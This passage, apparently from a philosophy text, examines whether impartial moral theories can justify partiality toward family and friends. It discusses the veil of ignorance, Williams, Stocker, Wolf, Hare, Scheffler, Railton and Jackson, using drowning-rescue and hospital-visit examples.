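Suppose three children are drowning, and a mother on the bank can save either her own daughter or the other two. Someone behind the veil, with an equal chance of being each child, would want her to save the two, because this gives a two in three chance of survival instead of one in three. Counting the parents' grief is unlikely to change the answer, since the other two children presumably have parents as well. Maximin, the rule that Harsanyi criticized, produces a tie because a child dies either way. Breaking the tie by comparing the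 second-worst positions also favours saving the two.

Now suppose people behind the veil choose a rule for their whole lives, before they know whether they will ever be in such an accident. Each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being one of three children in danger. If rescuers must save the greater number, one of the three dies, so each person's risk of dying this way is 1 in 3,000. If parents save their own, two of the three die and the risk is 2 in 3,000. The partial rule therefore adds a 1 in 3,000 risk of losing 100 units, an expected loss of about 0.033 units per person.

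People behind the veil should choose the partial rule if having devoted parents is worth more than 0.033 units to them. If 100 units stand for eighty equally good years, 0.033 units is about ten days, and it is hard to believe that a childhood with devoted parents is worth less than ten days of life. So the veil can favour the mother when people choose a rule, even though it counts against her when they choose for one accident.

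The calculation assumes that people cannot have the devotion without the partial rule. Perhaps parents could be just as loving from day to day and still save the greater number in an emergency. People behind the veil would then prefer that combination, because it would give them devoted parents without the extra risk. A defender of the partial rule has to argue that a mother who was prepared to let her daughter drown to save two strangers would not love her in the same way, or that the daughter would be worse off for knowing it. I think there is probably some truth in this, but it is a psychological claim that reasoning from behind the veil cannot establish.

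### Who is behind the veil

The figure of 1 in 1,000 is invented, and the right figure depends partly on whom the veil covers. In a rich country, few children die because a stranger put his own child first. But if Singer was right that donors could save lives abroad with money they now spend on their families, a person who might turn out to be anyone in the world faces a much greater risk. At 1 in 10, each person would lose about 3.3 units under the partial rule, or more than two and a half years out of eighty. Having devoted parents might be worth even that loss, but people behind a worldwide veil would have a strong reason to look for a rule that let parents love their children but limited what they spent on them.

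Sen calls impartiality *closed* if only the members of a fixed group take part in the assessment, and *open* if the assessment also considers the views of outsiders. He considers Rawls's original position closed, because the parties know they belong to a particular society. The veil stops them from favouring their own positions within that society, but does not remove any prejudice they all share. They may also neglect outsiders whose lives their decisions affect. Sen borrows Smith's example of societies in which custom had made infanticide acceptable. A member of such a society could be perfectly fair to his fellow citizens and never question the practice.

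Ben-Moshe makes the same point about slavery. In a slaveholding society, a judge who tries to consider "all concerned" may think only of other slaveholders. Ben-Moshe proposes a spectator who represents any person at all and whose verdicts limit what the spectator of a particular society can approve.

Rawls did suggest a further agreement behind a second veil, where representatives of different societies would settle fair rules for relations between states. Elmore (2025), in *Sen on Open and Closed Impartiality*, also defends him by arguing that the original position belongs to a larger theory with plenty of room for outside criticism, including through reflective equilibrium. That may be an adequate defence of Rawls's theory as a whole, but it also suggests that the theory's openness comes more from reflection outside the veil than from the veil itself. Limiting the veil to one country's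 members favours them over foreigners before anyone chooses a principle.

### Partial rules from impartial foundations

In 1982 T. M. Scanlon proposed a test without a veil. The parties know who they are, but they want to reach an agreement that everyone could reasonably accept. An act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any system of rules that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for informed and unforced agreement. Parents could object to a rule that made them leave their own children to drown, because they would have to give up what they care about most. The two other children could object to a rule that let parents save their own, because they would die under it. One answer is that in most emergencies the same rule would lead their own parents to save them first. Scanlon's test replaces the arithmetic with a judgement about which objection is more reasonable, and people may disagree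 about that.

Brian Barry also combined impartial rules with partial conduct, in *Justice as Impartiality* (1995). He complained that consequentialism extends to all of life a kind of impartiality that common sense expects only of judges and bureaucrats in their official roles. Hooker, by contrast, assesses rules by how much overall good would result if people generally accepted them. His theory comes closest to the calculation about the three children, since he too would compare the value of devoted parents with the lives lost because of their devotion.

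All three theories rest on second-order impartiality. They can also support a special obligation to favour one's own, not just a permission. Children benefit from their parents' devotion, and a rule that merely allowed it would give them little security. So there is an impartial case for requiring parents to put their own children first, within limits.

Partialists may accept all these rules and still think that the theories give the wrong reason for them. On Hooker's account, the mother should save her daughter because general acceptance of a rule to that effect does more good than the alternatives. A partialist would say she should save her because the girl is her daughter. An impartialist can answer, in the spirit of Godwin's later concessions, that the mother need not think about the rule as she dives in. But this doesn't answer the partialist's objection, which is about what makes her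 act right.

The two explanations have different implications if circumstances change. If such accidents became common, or children did just as well without devoted parents, at some point the partial rule would do more harm than good, and people behind the veil would drop it. Impartialists can accept this and say that parental favouritism would then be wrong for the same sort of reason that a judge's favouritism is wrong now. A partialist could agree that the mother would have to save the two strangers, but would add that she still had a duty to her daughter, which the other two lives outweighed.

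## Williams, Stocker and Wolf against the demand for impartial justification, 1973 to 2012

The British philosopher Bernard Williams (1929–2003) thought that a rescuer who relied on a rule like Hooker's to justify saving her own daughter had already gone wrong. Ross asked for no such justification but still regarded family ties as sources of duty, whereas Williams doubted that someone who loves a drowning person should be thinking about duties or permissions at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006), he tried in much of his work to find out how moral theory could avoid alienating people from what they care about most.

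### Integrity and ground projects

Williams made his integrity objection in 1973, in a book of two essays, one for utilitarianism and one against. In one of his examples, George, an unemployed chemist with small children, can take a job in a laboratory that works on chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such work, but if he turns the job down, it will go to a man who will pursue the research with more zeal. In another example, Jim arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers, and their captain offers to let nineteen go if Jim shoots one. Under utilitarianism, George should take the job and Jim should shoot. Williams disagreed about George. He thought that Jim probably should shoot, but that utilitarianism makes this look far too obvious.

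Williams objected that utilitarianism counts George's distress at taking the job along with everyone else's feelings, and requires him to set his convictions aside if the total goes against him. That total depends heavily on what other people plan to do. If the rival chemist had been lazy, George could have kept his principles. Williams thought it absurd to expect a man to drop the commitments he has built his life around whenever other people's plans change the total. He called this an attack on George's integrity, meaning George's ability to act from his own convictions.

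A utilitarian can reply that the victims of these weapons have convictions and families too, and that George is keeping his hands clean at their expense. To answer this, Williams needed some reason why a person's own commitments should have more authority over her than other people's do. He offered one in a 1976 paper, *Persons, Character and Morality*, which introduced the idea of a ground project. This is a project, or more often a set of projects, that gives a person reason to go on living at all. Thomas, in *The Ethical Philosophy of Bernard Williams*, places ground projects at the top of a person's practical commitments. They need not be selfish, since a woman might live for her children or for a political cause. The argument runs roughly as follows:

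1. A person has reason to care about the future, and so about acting morally in it, only if she has reason to go on living.
2. Her ground projects give her that reason.
3. An impartial morality can require her to abandon them whenever the general good demands it.
4. It can therefore require her to give up what gave her a reason to care about morality, and she may reasonably refuse.

This argument explains why a woman might be unable to see the point of a morality that told her to let her children drown. But it covers much less than ordinary partiality does, because most favours to friends and relations are small, like buying a child a second bicycle, and hardly anyone lives for the sake of those. The argument also protects ground projects of every kind, including a gangster's devotion to his gang. The stranger in the water also has ground projects, which she will lose if she dies.

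Williams's argument also gives people reasons to favour those close to them without showing that they owe it to anyone. His general view of reasons makes special obligations harder to defend. He held that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation from her existing motives could lead her to do it. Thomas recounts his example of Owen Wingrave, from Benjamin Britten's opera. Owen's family insist that he has a reason to continue their military tradition by joining the army, and Owen is equally sure that he has none. Williams thought the family were bluffing. If he was right, a man who tells his estranged sister that she has a reason to help him, whether or not she cares about him, may be bluffing too. Williams could still call her callous, but defenders of special obligations usually want to say that she has a reason to help even after the affection has gone.

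### Which thought is one too many

In the same 1976 paper, Williams made his best-known remark about partiality in response to the legal philosopher Charles Fried. Fried had considered a man who could save only one of two people in equal danger, one of them his wife. As the philosopher Daniel Callcut explains, Fried suggested that if impartiality favours neither person, the man may let the chance fact that one of them is his wife decide. This would be no more unfair than a lottery, since the other person could just as easily have been the one married to the rescuer.

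Williams replied that this gives the man "one thought too many". His wife might hope that his motive for saving her, fully spelled out, was that she was his wife. On Fried's account, his motive also includes the thought that it is permissible to save one's wife in situations of this kind. Williams objected only to this added thought. Harry Frankfurt later wondered whether even "she is my wife" was a thought too many, since a man who loves a woman and sees her drowning would presumably just jump in.

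Philosophers have disagreed about when the man should not be thinking about permission. If the objection is only to his thinking about it during the rescue, any moral theory can agree, because he may arrive too late if he stops to consult his principles.

A stronger reading is that the thought should not be one of the man's standing motives, even if he never pauses over it. Suppose he dives in at once, but only because he decided years ago that morality allows husbands to do this. His wife may still feel that he did not quite do it for her. On the strongest reading, he should not make his readiness to save her depend on moral permission even when he considers the question calmly, with nobody in danger.

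None of these readings implies that love should shut out every other consideration. Futility Closet's *The Drowning Wife* (2019) quotes the philosopher Troy Jollimore as saying that the husband must find his wife's danger so important that it "simply drives everything else from his mind". Raja Halwani answered that this sounds terrible, since a man can be moved by the thought of his wife without losing every other thought. Halwani seems clearly right, because if the quickest way to reach her were to push a child off a raft, the husband should still notice the child.

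### Stocker's hospital visitor

Michael Stocker's paper of the same year, *The schizophrenia of modern ethical theories*, best illustrates the reading about standing motives. Stocker (1976) argued that a good life requires harmony between what people value and what moves them. He thought the leading theories made this impossible. They count love and friendship as valuable, or at least should, but a person who took her motives from the theories could not love anyone or be anyone's friend.

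In Stocker's example, a patient recovering from a long illness is bored and restless when Smith comes across town to visit him again. The patient thanks him so warmly that Smith protests that he always tries to do what he thinks is his duty. The patient first takes this for modesty, but as they talk it becomes clear that Smith means it literally, and that friendship is not essentially why he came. He may have come because he knows of nobody who needs cheering up more, or nobody who is easier to cheer up. Stocker thinks the visit lacks something, including something of moral worth.

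Stocker argued that these theories leave out the person. Someone who visits in order to produce pleasure would do as well to visit anyone else who would enjoy it equally. G. E. Moore's utilitarianism treats love as good in itself, but if the aim is to bring about as much of that good as possible, the beloved is still replaceable by anyone who would inspire the same amount. Stocker thought that duty-based theories had the same defect.

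An obvious way out is to separate the theory from the motives, as Godwin did in his later work. Smith would visit out of affection, and the general good would explain why his affection is good. Stocker is unconvinced. He grants that indirect strategies may work in economics, where people can make everyone richer by each looking after themselves. But he thinks that once a man believes his love for his child needs some justification beyond the child, he can carry on as before only by something like self-deception. This is too strong. Plenty of people believe that evolution or upbringing explains why they love their children, and still love them. A belief about why love is justified might be no more disturbing, and Peter Railton argued in 1984 that a loving husband could hold one without deceiving himself.

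Stocker's example is also weaker evidence against impartiality than it may seem. If Smith had explained that he came because of a special obligation to his friends, one that rests on no impartial principle, the patient would be almost as disappointed. The visit is spoiled because Smith acted from duty, and it makes little difference whether the duty was to one friend or to mankind. Stocker doesn't reject such duties. He observes in a note that affection sometimes fades, and that duty can then secure at least a minimum of what love normally provides. He suggests that how often one family member acts toward another from duty is a rough measure of how much love is lacking.

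### Duty as a limit

The Kantian philosophers Barbara Herman and Marcia Baron replied by giving duty this sort of supporting role. In a 1981 paper, Herman imagined a kind-hearted person who sees someone struggling with a heavy load late at night at the back door of an art museum. Sympathy alone would lead her to help a thief. She needs a commitment to doing only what is permissible, but this can stay in the background. When she helps a neighbour carry his shopping, she acts from kindness, and her sense of duty only ensures that she would have stopped if something had been wrong. Baron argued in 1984 that duty works best as a secondary motive that regulates what people do from love or friendship.

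Smith could then visit out of simple affection and still be someone who would have stayed at home if his own child had been ill. The husband could dive in for his drowning wife's sake and still be someone who would not push a child off a raft to reach her. The thought about permission need not be part of what moves either man, so this seems to answer the reading about the moment of rescue completely and the one about standing motives well.

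In some cases, the rescuer badly needs the thought that Williams considers one too many, that morality permits him to favor the person he saves. The word "wife" makes people imagine a reasonably happy marriage. If a loyal gang member saved his drowning leader solely because "he is one of ours", most people would wish he had a different motive. Williams asks what the man's wife might hope, but the stranger's husband, if he were watching, might hope that the rescuer would consider whether he was justified in favoring his wife.

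### Wolf on how much morality should govern

Susan Wolf defended the strongest reading most fully, for reasons that go back to her earlier work. In *Moral Saints*, Wolf (1982) described a person whose every action is as morally good as possible. Such a saint might be a Loving Saint, whose happiness lies in helping others, or a Rational Saint, who wants what other people want but sacrifices it to duty. A saint who is raising money for Oxfam is not reading Victorian novels or playing the oboe. Wolf thought the Loving Saint gives up other pleasures so easily that he seems never to have loved them, and that the Rational Saint may suffer from extreme self-hatred. She was glad that neither she nor the people she cared about most were moral saints.

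In *Saints*, Robert Merrihew Adams (1984) doubted Wolf's portrait of the moral saint, pointing out that the people one first thinks of as saints were rarely dull and fascinated nearly everyone who dealt with them. This is a fair point about St Francis, but it is a weaker objection to Wolf's claim about what a perfectly moral person could value for its own sake, since the saints of history may not have fitted her definition.

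That claim applies Williams's phrase beyond rescues. A utilitarian can find time for literature or roses because they make people happy. But according to Wolf, he values them *as* contributions to the general happiness and must be ready to exchange them for anything that contributes more. Someone who loves roses for their beauty may refuse the exchange. Wolf thought a Kantian would have a similar difficulty if reverence for the moral law had to lie behind everything he did. She thought this was hardly the motive one hopes a father has when he acts for his son. She also noted Kant's duties of apathy and self-mastery, which require people to keep their passions from interfering with calm deliberation. So a Kantian who leaves duty in the background may still have to control his attachments closely.

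Unlike most critics of impartial theories, Wolf did not conclude that they were false. She argued that the flaws of someone who follows a moral theory perfectly need not be flaws in what the theory says about morality. She thought utilitarians had no good reason to give up their theory just because saints are poor company, since the happiness a more rounded life would add is tiny compared with the suffering a saint could relieve. This concession limits what Williams and Stocker can establish by describing unhappy marriages and disappointing visits, because a principle can be true even if following it makes people worse company.

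Wolf rejected the assumption that it is always better to be morally better. She described a second way of evaluating lives, the "point of view of individual perfection", which asks what sort of person it would be good to be. This differs from self-interest, because it might be good for someone to have interests that do not benefit her. Sidgwick's dualism of practical reason had left no room for anything besides morality and self-interest. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Variety of Values*, a review of Wolf's collected essays, credits her with showing how shallow the usual contrast between the two is.

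In *Morality and Partiality* (1992), Wolf applied this to love. She accepted that all people equally deserve well-being and respect, and that morality therefore requires people to act in ways that any reasonable person should find acceptable, but she denied that it requires them to care equally about everyone. These claims are a familiar form of second-order impartiality, and Hooker or Scanlon could agree with nearly all of them. According to Times Higher Education's *The Variety of Values*, Wolf thinks that people must "do something for the world but not everything".

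Wolf then described a mother whose son has committed a crime. He will suffer greatly if the police catch him, but if they don't, an innocent man will go to prison in his place. Hiding the son is hard to defend on impartial grounds, and Wolf did not try to. She asked instead why impartial morality should be decisive for a woman whose life is so closely bound up with her son's. On this view, the mother may know she is acting wrongly and still not be acting unreasonably.

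In a 2012 essay about Williams's remark, Wolf argued that the thought that a man is permitted to save his wife could be one too many even in calm reflection. A husband who keeps duty in the background, as Herman and Baron recommend, still ranks morality first and his wife second. His love is conditional, though he may never notice because the condition is nearly always met. Wolf did not think a good person had to rank commitments in that order. Her view allows him to discuss the case in a philosophy seminar, but she objects if his readiness to save his wife depends on the outcome.

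Wolf's case is strong if the condition applies to the love itself, but weaker if it applies only to what the husband may do out of love. A woman can be sure of her husband's devotion and also sure that he wouldn't frame an innocent man for her, and it is not obvious that she should want him to be different. Perhaps he would refuse because he cared about the innocent man, without any general commitment to obeying morality. That would satisfy Wolf, but then the strongest reading requires something quite close to what Herman and Baron describe.

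Wolf also gives a practical reason for limiting morality's authority. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she thinks people will respect moral demands less if morality overrides everything and leaves them no freedom to live lives they find rewarding. An impartialist could use the same argument to show that morality should demand less.

Wolf does not say how the mother should choose. In 1982 she had already doubted that any further theory could rank moral and non-moral reasons against each other. Her argument also supports special obligations less than it first appears to, because if the mother hides her son out of love and against morality, she is not fulfilling a duty to him. Ross would have said that she has moral duties to both her son and the innocent man, and asked which was weightier. Wolf accepts that morality is mostly impartial and treats love as a non-moral reason that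 competes with it, whereas Scheffler argued from 1997 that relationships themselves give rise to duties.

### Whether stepping back makes people impartial

Wolf's mother could reflect for years and keep her loyalty. A Kantian might reply that she has not fully stepped back from her own desires, and that anyone who does will see herself as one person among many and give everyone's aims the same standing. Williams argued in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) that this reply confuses deciding what to do with finding out what is true.

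If the mother wants to know how deep a river is, she should take other people's measurements as seriously as her own, because they are measuring the same river. But if she is deciding whom to pull out of it, the answer will be her own action, and her own desires and deliberation will bring it about. Thomas explains that standing back from her desires does not oblige her to reconcile them with everyone else's, as she would have to reconcile conflicting measurements. A self detached from all its desires would have no reason to satisfy any of them. Williams asked whether this kind of reflection would "leave anyone in particular for me to be". He also thought that theories which detach people from their lives, and then permit them to live those lives, have gone wrong before they give that permission.

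This is probably Williams's most important contribution to the question of whether reflection leads to impartiality. If he is right, it does so only with a further premise. But Sidgwick and Singer each supplied one, and Williams's argument doesn't show that their premises are false.

### Reflection and ethical knowledge

Williams also thought that reflection could make people lose knowledge they had. His argument concerns what he called thick ethical concepts, which both describe and evaluate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists his examples as *coward*, *lie*, *brutality* and *gratitude*. To see how such concepts work, Williams imagined a "hypertraditional" society whose members share the same thick concepts and rarely ask general questions about them.

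Suppose people in this society call someone *unbrotherly* if he abandons kin who are in trouble. If they learn that a man they called unbrotherly was away and never heard about his brother's illness, they withdraw the charge. Their judgements respond to the facts as knowledge requires. An outsider who would never use the word can still understand it and agree that what they say with it is true. Williams therefore argues that they can know that a man is unbrotherly.

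Now someone asks whether it is right to judge people in this way. After that, the villagers may be unable to keep using the word with conviction. They will probably turn to more general ideas, such as what is right or best, but Williams thought that no systematic body of ethical knowledge exists at that level. He drew the "notably un-Socratic conclusion" that reflection in ethics can destroy knowledge. He meant that the villagers have lost the ability to form beliefs of that kind, not that their old judgements have become false or that they never knew what they thought they knew.

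If this can happen, a woman who reflects and then stops feeling bound to her brother may have lost a way of understanding what they do to each other, rather than seen through a mistake. Godwin assumed that people who saw things as they are would understand more than they did before, but Williams gives some reason to think that they might also lose some understanding.

The argument depends on treating the villagers' judgements as part of their way of life. Williams admits that one could instead treat them as attempts to discover the truth about values, much as ancient beliefs about the stars were attempts at astronomy. On that model, calling something *unbrotherly* implies that brothers really have a special claim. If reflection shows that they don't, the villagers never had the knowledge they are supposed to have lost. Godwin would surely choose this model. Williams thought the example itself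 gave no decisive reason to choose either model.

Losing ethical knowledge is not always bad. A clan may be very reliable at judging which daughters have brought dishonour on it, and its members would be better off without the concept. Williams did not want to protect traditional knowledge by discouraging questions. He thought that suppressing reflection for that purpose could only lead to disaster, and compared it to a woman killing her children because they have disrupted her life, which would not bring her old life back. People who lose ethical knowledge may gain an understanding of history and of themselves, and he denied that having ethical knowledge was always best.

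Williams's remarks about past hierarchies suggest one way to tell when a loyalty should be given up. Many societies justified their hierarchies with myths about religious or metaphysical necessity, which people can no longer believe. Williams also thought it right to ask whether people accepted such a justification only because of the power it was supposed to justify. A daughter who concludes that her family taught her a duty of obedience because it kept her obedient has a good reason to give up that duty. If she stops visiting her brother only because she thinks nobody's good counts for more than anyone else's, she has discovered nothing discreditable about her loyalty to him. But a loyalty could pass this test and Godwin would still condemn it, since his objection to saving one's mother did not depend on how people came to love their mothers.

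Williams thought that when people's loyalties survive reflection, what they need is what he called confidence, rather than certainty or a decision to be loyal. He regarded confidence as mainly a social state that depends on institutions, upbringing and public discussion, and he thought philosophy could not tell people how to produce it. So if one sister stayed in the village and the other left, they might disagree about whether they still owed their brother anything, even if they had reflected equally carefully.

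## How impartial theories made room for partial lives, 1981 to 1995

Stocker's hospital visitor took his motives directly from his moral theory, which made him poor company. Between 1981 and 1991, several philosophers replied that people can accept an impartial theory without taking their motives directly from it. Most of them were defending consequentialism, the view that people should always bring about the best outcome they can, counting everyone equally. They argued that people who want to meet this standard should usually love and favour a few others.

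### Hare's archangel

In *Moral Thinking* (1981), the Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare distinguished two levels of moral thought. At the critical level, a person imagines herself in the place of everyone her act would affect, gives their preferences the same weight as her own, and works out what would be best overall. At the intuitive level, she follows principles and feelings she acquired while growing up, such as the principle that parents should look after their children.

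To explain why people need both levels, Hare imagined an archangel with "superhuman powers of thought, superhuman knowledge and no human weaknesses", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him. The archangel can do without habits because he immediately sees the best act in every case. Humans are slow and badly informed, and they tend to find reasons for whatever suits them. Hare thought they should use critical thinking mainly to choose which habits to acquire and teach, and to decide what to do when habits conflict.

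Hare's impartial archangel would advise mothers to favour their own children. Hare thought that if mothers cared equally about every child in the world, children would be worse looked after than they are now, because responsibility spread so thinly would hardly motivate anyone. Sidgwick had made a similar argument a century earlier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his warning that people who stifled their natural affections would have only "a very feeble counterpoise to self-love".

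Suppose a mother's love leads her to the best act in 90 choices out of 100, and loses two units of good in each of the other ten, or 20 in all. If she weighed everyone's interests afresh each time, she might go wrong in 30 choices and lose one unit in each, or 30 in all. The archangel would advise her to keep the love, even though it will mislead her ten times. But if one of those ten is a choice between her child and five others, that mistake could lose more good than the habit saves. The archangel might therefore recommend a habit with exceptions.

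Hare's argument for partial habits is strongest when people have little time or knowledge. A mother in a burning building should probably distrust any clever calculation she makes. A donor with a month to compare charities can calculate more reliably. If she concludes that her money would do far more good abroad than on her son's skiing holiday, the only reason Hare can give her to follow her habit anyway is that she may have reasoned badly. Hooker thinks the best rules determine which acts are right, whereas Hare thinks the archangel's verdict on the particular case does, and that habits are only a means of getting closer to that verdict.

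### Scheffler's prerogative

Scheffler, in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982, revised 1994), relaxed the standard itself. He thought that people care about their own projects out of all proportion to the importance of those projects from an impersonal standpoint, and that morality may reflect this. He therefore proposed an "agent-centred prerogative", which lets each person give her own interests some multiple of the weight she gives to other people's. Suppose that a woman would like to bring about an outcome *P*, although she could bring about a better one, *O*. Let *c* be what she would lose by choosing *O*, and let *M* be the multiple. She may choose *P* if and only if, for every better outcome *O* open to her:

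value of *O* − value of *P* ≤ *M* × *c*

Suppose *M* is 10, and the woman has £10,000 that is worth 5 units to her. Giving it away would save a stranger whose life is worth 50 units to him, so giving is better by 50 − 5 = 45 units. That is less than ten times her loss, which is 50, so she may keep the money. If the money would save two such strangers, giving would be better by 95 units, and she would have to give. If *M* were zero, she would always have to do what was best, and with a very large *M* she could be almost completely selfish. Scheffler did not say how large *M* should be.

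The prerogative also covers some favours to relatives. Suppose that the woman can save either her brother or two strangers, that each life is worth 50 units, and that she would lose 10 units through grief if her brother died. Saving the strangers is better by 100 − 50 − 10 = 40 units, and ten times her loss is 100, so she may save her brother. But she may also let him drown and save the strangers. If she has grown indifferent to him and would lose nothing by his death, she *must* save them. The prerogative only permits her to protect what she cares about, whereas a special obligation is supposed to bind her even when she has stopped caring.

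Shelly Kagan, in *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?* (1984), objected that the prerogative would also permit people to harm others for their own ends. Suppose the woman will inherit £10,000 if the stranger dies, and she could poison him without anyone finding out. If she leaves him alone, she forgoes 5 units and he keeps 50. Leaving him alone is better overall by 45 units, which is again less than ten times her loss, so the prerogative permits her to poison him. The condition compares only the sizes of gains and losses, so it cannot distinguish between keeping one's money and killing someone to get more.

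Scheffler could not easily answer by adding a prohibition on killing, because he had argued in the same book that a good rationale for such prohibitions is surprisingly hard to find. He could instead apply the multiple only when people fail to help, not when they do harm. The woman could then keep her £10,000 but not kill for it, though she might still be allowed to kill one person to save five. This restriction gives more acceptable answers, but the rationale for the prerogative doesn't support it. The prerogative lets her favour her own projects because they matter so much to her, and they matter just as much when she has to poison someone to carry them out.

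### John and Anne, Juan and Linda

Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, thought consequentialists could make room for personal commitments without changing their standard of right action. He began with a model husband, John. When a friend praises his devotion to his wife, Anne, John explains that people should help those they are especially well placed to help. He knows Anne's needs better than anyone else, his affection makes the work a pleasure, and marriage would be awful if people didn't take special care of the ones they love. All this may be true, but Anne might be hurt to hear it, because she had hoped John cared for her at least partly for her own sake.

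Juan is just as devoted to his wife, Linda, but when a friend asks why, he says that he loves her, and that after all they have been through, doing things for her is almost a part of him. The friend then asks about the needier people he could be helping. Juan replies that the world is better when people can have marriages like theirs, and that nobody could have one if everyone kept asking who needed help most. He adds that he can't always put his family first, but that people who try to save the world by themselves tend to burn out.

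Juan is not hiding anything from Linda or himself. He can defend his marriage on impartial grounds when someone asks, but he doesn't need the defence in order to love her. Railton explains this by distinguishing between a way of deciding and a standard of rightness:

- **Subjective consequentialism** is a way of deciding. Whenever people have a choice, they should try to work out which act would do the most good, and then do it.
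- **Objective consequentialism** is a standard of rightness. The right act is the one that would in fact do the most good, however the person came to choose it.

A *sophisticated consequentialist* is committed to meeting the objective standard but not to any particular way of deciding. She will avoid calculating whenever it makes things worse, as it does in John's marriage. Railton compares her to a tennis player whose obsession with winning spoils his game. He follows a coach's advice and learns to concentrate on the play for its own sake, and he then enjoys it more and wins more often. He would have given up the experiment if his game had suffered, but that doesn't make his love of tennis a pretence.

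The same structure connects Juan's marriage to his morality. He rarely acts *in order to* do what is right, but he would try to live differently if he came to think that his way of life was not morally defensible. Railton calls this a counterfactual condition. If Juan is a consequentialist, whether his life is defensible ultimately depends on whether some other life open to him would do more good.

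Railton best illustrates the consequences with Juan and Linda, a couple who work in different places and meet every other week. One week Linda sounds low, and Juan decides to make an extra trip to see her. He knows that the fare would do more good if he stayed at home and sent it to Oxfam, where it would pay for a well in a drought-stricken village, even allowing for Linda's unhappiness and his own guilt. Railton concludes that the trip is wrong. But if Juan were capable of staying at home, he might be a colder man who did less good over his whole life. If so, he should have the character that leads him to make the trip, even though making it is wrong.

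Richard Arneson accepts that this conclusion is consistent, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. But most people do not think that friendship inevitably leads to wrongdoing, even blameless wrongdoing. Railton replies that calling the trip wrong means only that Juan could have done something better. He suspects that people who call it right are partly reacting to the sort of man who would write a cheque while his wife was miserable. This reasonably explains why nobody would blame Juan. But it doesn't give Linda any claim to his company beyond the good it does her, and she may think she has such a claim.

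### Jackson on knowing a few people well

Railton's standard depends on what would in fact happen, which people often cannot know. Jackson (1991), in *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*, thought a moral theory has to guide people who are uncertain. His example is a doctor, Jill, whose patient has a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C would cure it completely and the other would kill him, but she can't tell which is which. Giving the drug that cures him would have the best result, but Jill plainly ought to give drug A. Jackson writes that "we must perforce use what is available to us at the time" (quoted in Heydari Fard, 2018, *Decision-Theoretic Consequentialism and the Desire-Luck Problem*). On his view, people should therefore maximize expected value, weighting each possible result by its probability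 as Harsanyi's observer does.

Jackson used this to explain why people may concentrate on their family and friends. They know what these people need, they can see whether their help is working, and they can keep helping for years. He compared the choice to policing a football crowd. Officers who each watch one section usually do better than officers who roam the whole stadium looking for the worst trouble, although an officer should leave his section for a disaster in another. Suppose a woman could either give her brother 10 units of benefit with a probability of 0.9 or give a stranger 12 units with a probability of 0.5. The expected values are 9 and 6, so she should help her brother.

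If she were equally sure of helping the stranger, the expected value would be 10.8, and she should help him instead. Michael Smith (2009) describes this kind of case in *Consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*. Bloggs has $100 to give either to his child or to a stranger. He believes that the stranger would gain slightly more and that the consequences are otherwise the same. He gives it to his child, as most parents would. Ignorance cannot justify his choice, because Smith has stipulated what he believes.

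Jackson's argument also picks out the wrong people. A man who has just learned that he has a ten-year-old daughter knows almost nothing about her, while her teacher may know exactly what she needs. Jackson's argument implies that the teacher has more reason than the father to concentrate on her. Most people would say the father already owes her something, including the effort of getting to know her. Donors also don't always need to know the people they help, because they can rely on the knowledge of an organisation that has been digging wells for decades. The better such an organisation gets at helping, the less Jackson's argument supports spending the money at home.

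Smith reads the nearest and dearest objection as a worry that if large numbers of people set out to maximize impartial value, they would give up the projects that make their lives worth living, and everyone might end up worse off. Railton and Jackson both have a good answer, since a consequentialist can advise against any way of life that makes everyone worse off. But Bloggs's $100 wouldn't ruin anyone's life, so this answer doesn't help him.

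### Friendship on an impartial condition

Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, argued that Railton had misidentified the problem. He focused on what motivates a friend to act, but relationships also differ in the conditions under which people would continue them. A salesman might enjoy a client's company and never think of money when they go fishing, but still stop seeing her if she took her business elsewhere. Most people would call this a business relationship. Juan's motives are as good as any husband's, but his marriage may look different to Linda once she learns that he would leave it if it stopped serving the general good.

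Railton had anticipated part of this objection. He pointed out that nearly all commitments are contingent, since people drift apart or discover that they were wrong about each other, and that "contingency is not expendability". A man can value both his wife and his child for their own sakes, although one must come second when their needs conflict. Railton also thought critics would have to show that Juan's particular condition would damage his marriage. He doubted it would, because the condition reflects Juan's moral character, which may be one of the things Linda loves about him.

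But Railton admits in a note that it probably matters what a commitment depends on, and this weakens his reply. If Juan would leave Linda because she had become cruel, his reason would be about her, but if he would leave because his time had become more valuable to a famine relief agency, his reason would have nothing to do with her. How one reads the counterfactual condition also matters. Many loving husbands would change their lives if they thought them morally indefensible, for instance if the family fortune turned out to come from fraud, but far fewer would do so merely because another life would do somewhat more good. Railton's portrait of Juan is attractive because readers naturally think of the husband who would give up a stolen fortune, but his theory requires a husband who would change his life merely to do somewhat more good.

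One could drop the separation between motive and standard. *The Alienation Objection*, a chapter of a current online textbook on utilitarianism, describes a "subsumption strategy", on which direct concern for particular people is already part of a utilitarian's motivation. On this account, a utilitarian helps Linda because he cares about her for her own sake, as he does about everyone else, and not in order to raise a total. This seems a good answer to Stocker's complaint that utilitarians leave out the person. But it doesn't explain why a utilitarian should care more about Linda than about the people who need the well.

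### Whether the theory has to be hidden

Hare and Railton both separate the theory that justifies a loyalty from the outlook of the person who feels it. In *The point of view of the universe* (2009), first given as a lecture in 1982, Williams found the same separation in Sidgwick and argued that the theory and the outlook could not be brought together. As a theorist, Sidgwick valued affection and loyalty for their results. But a person with these dispositions sees her brother as someone who matters in himself, and doesn't regard the dispositions as useful devices. They do good only because she sees him this way. If too many people adopted the theorist's outlook, they might lose the dispositions the theorist wants them to have.

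Sidgwick had accepted that it might sometimes be best to keep utilitarianism from the public. Williams called this "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors, because a small elite would know the real justification for everyone else's morality. A similar division can arise within one person, who may have to put the theory out of her mind when she is with her family.

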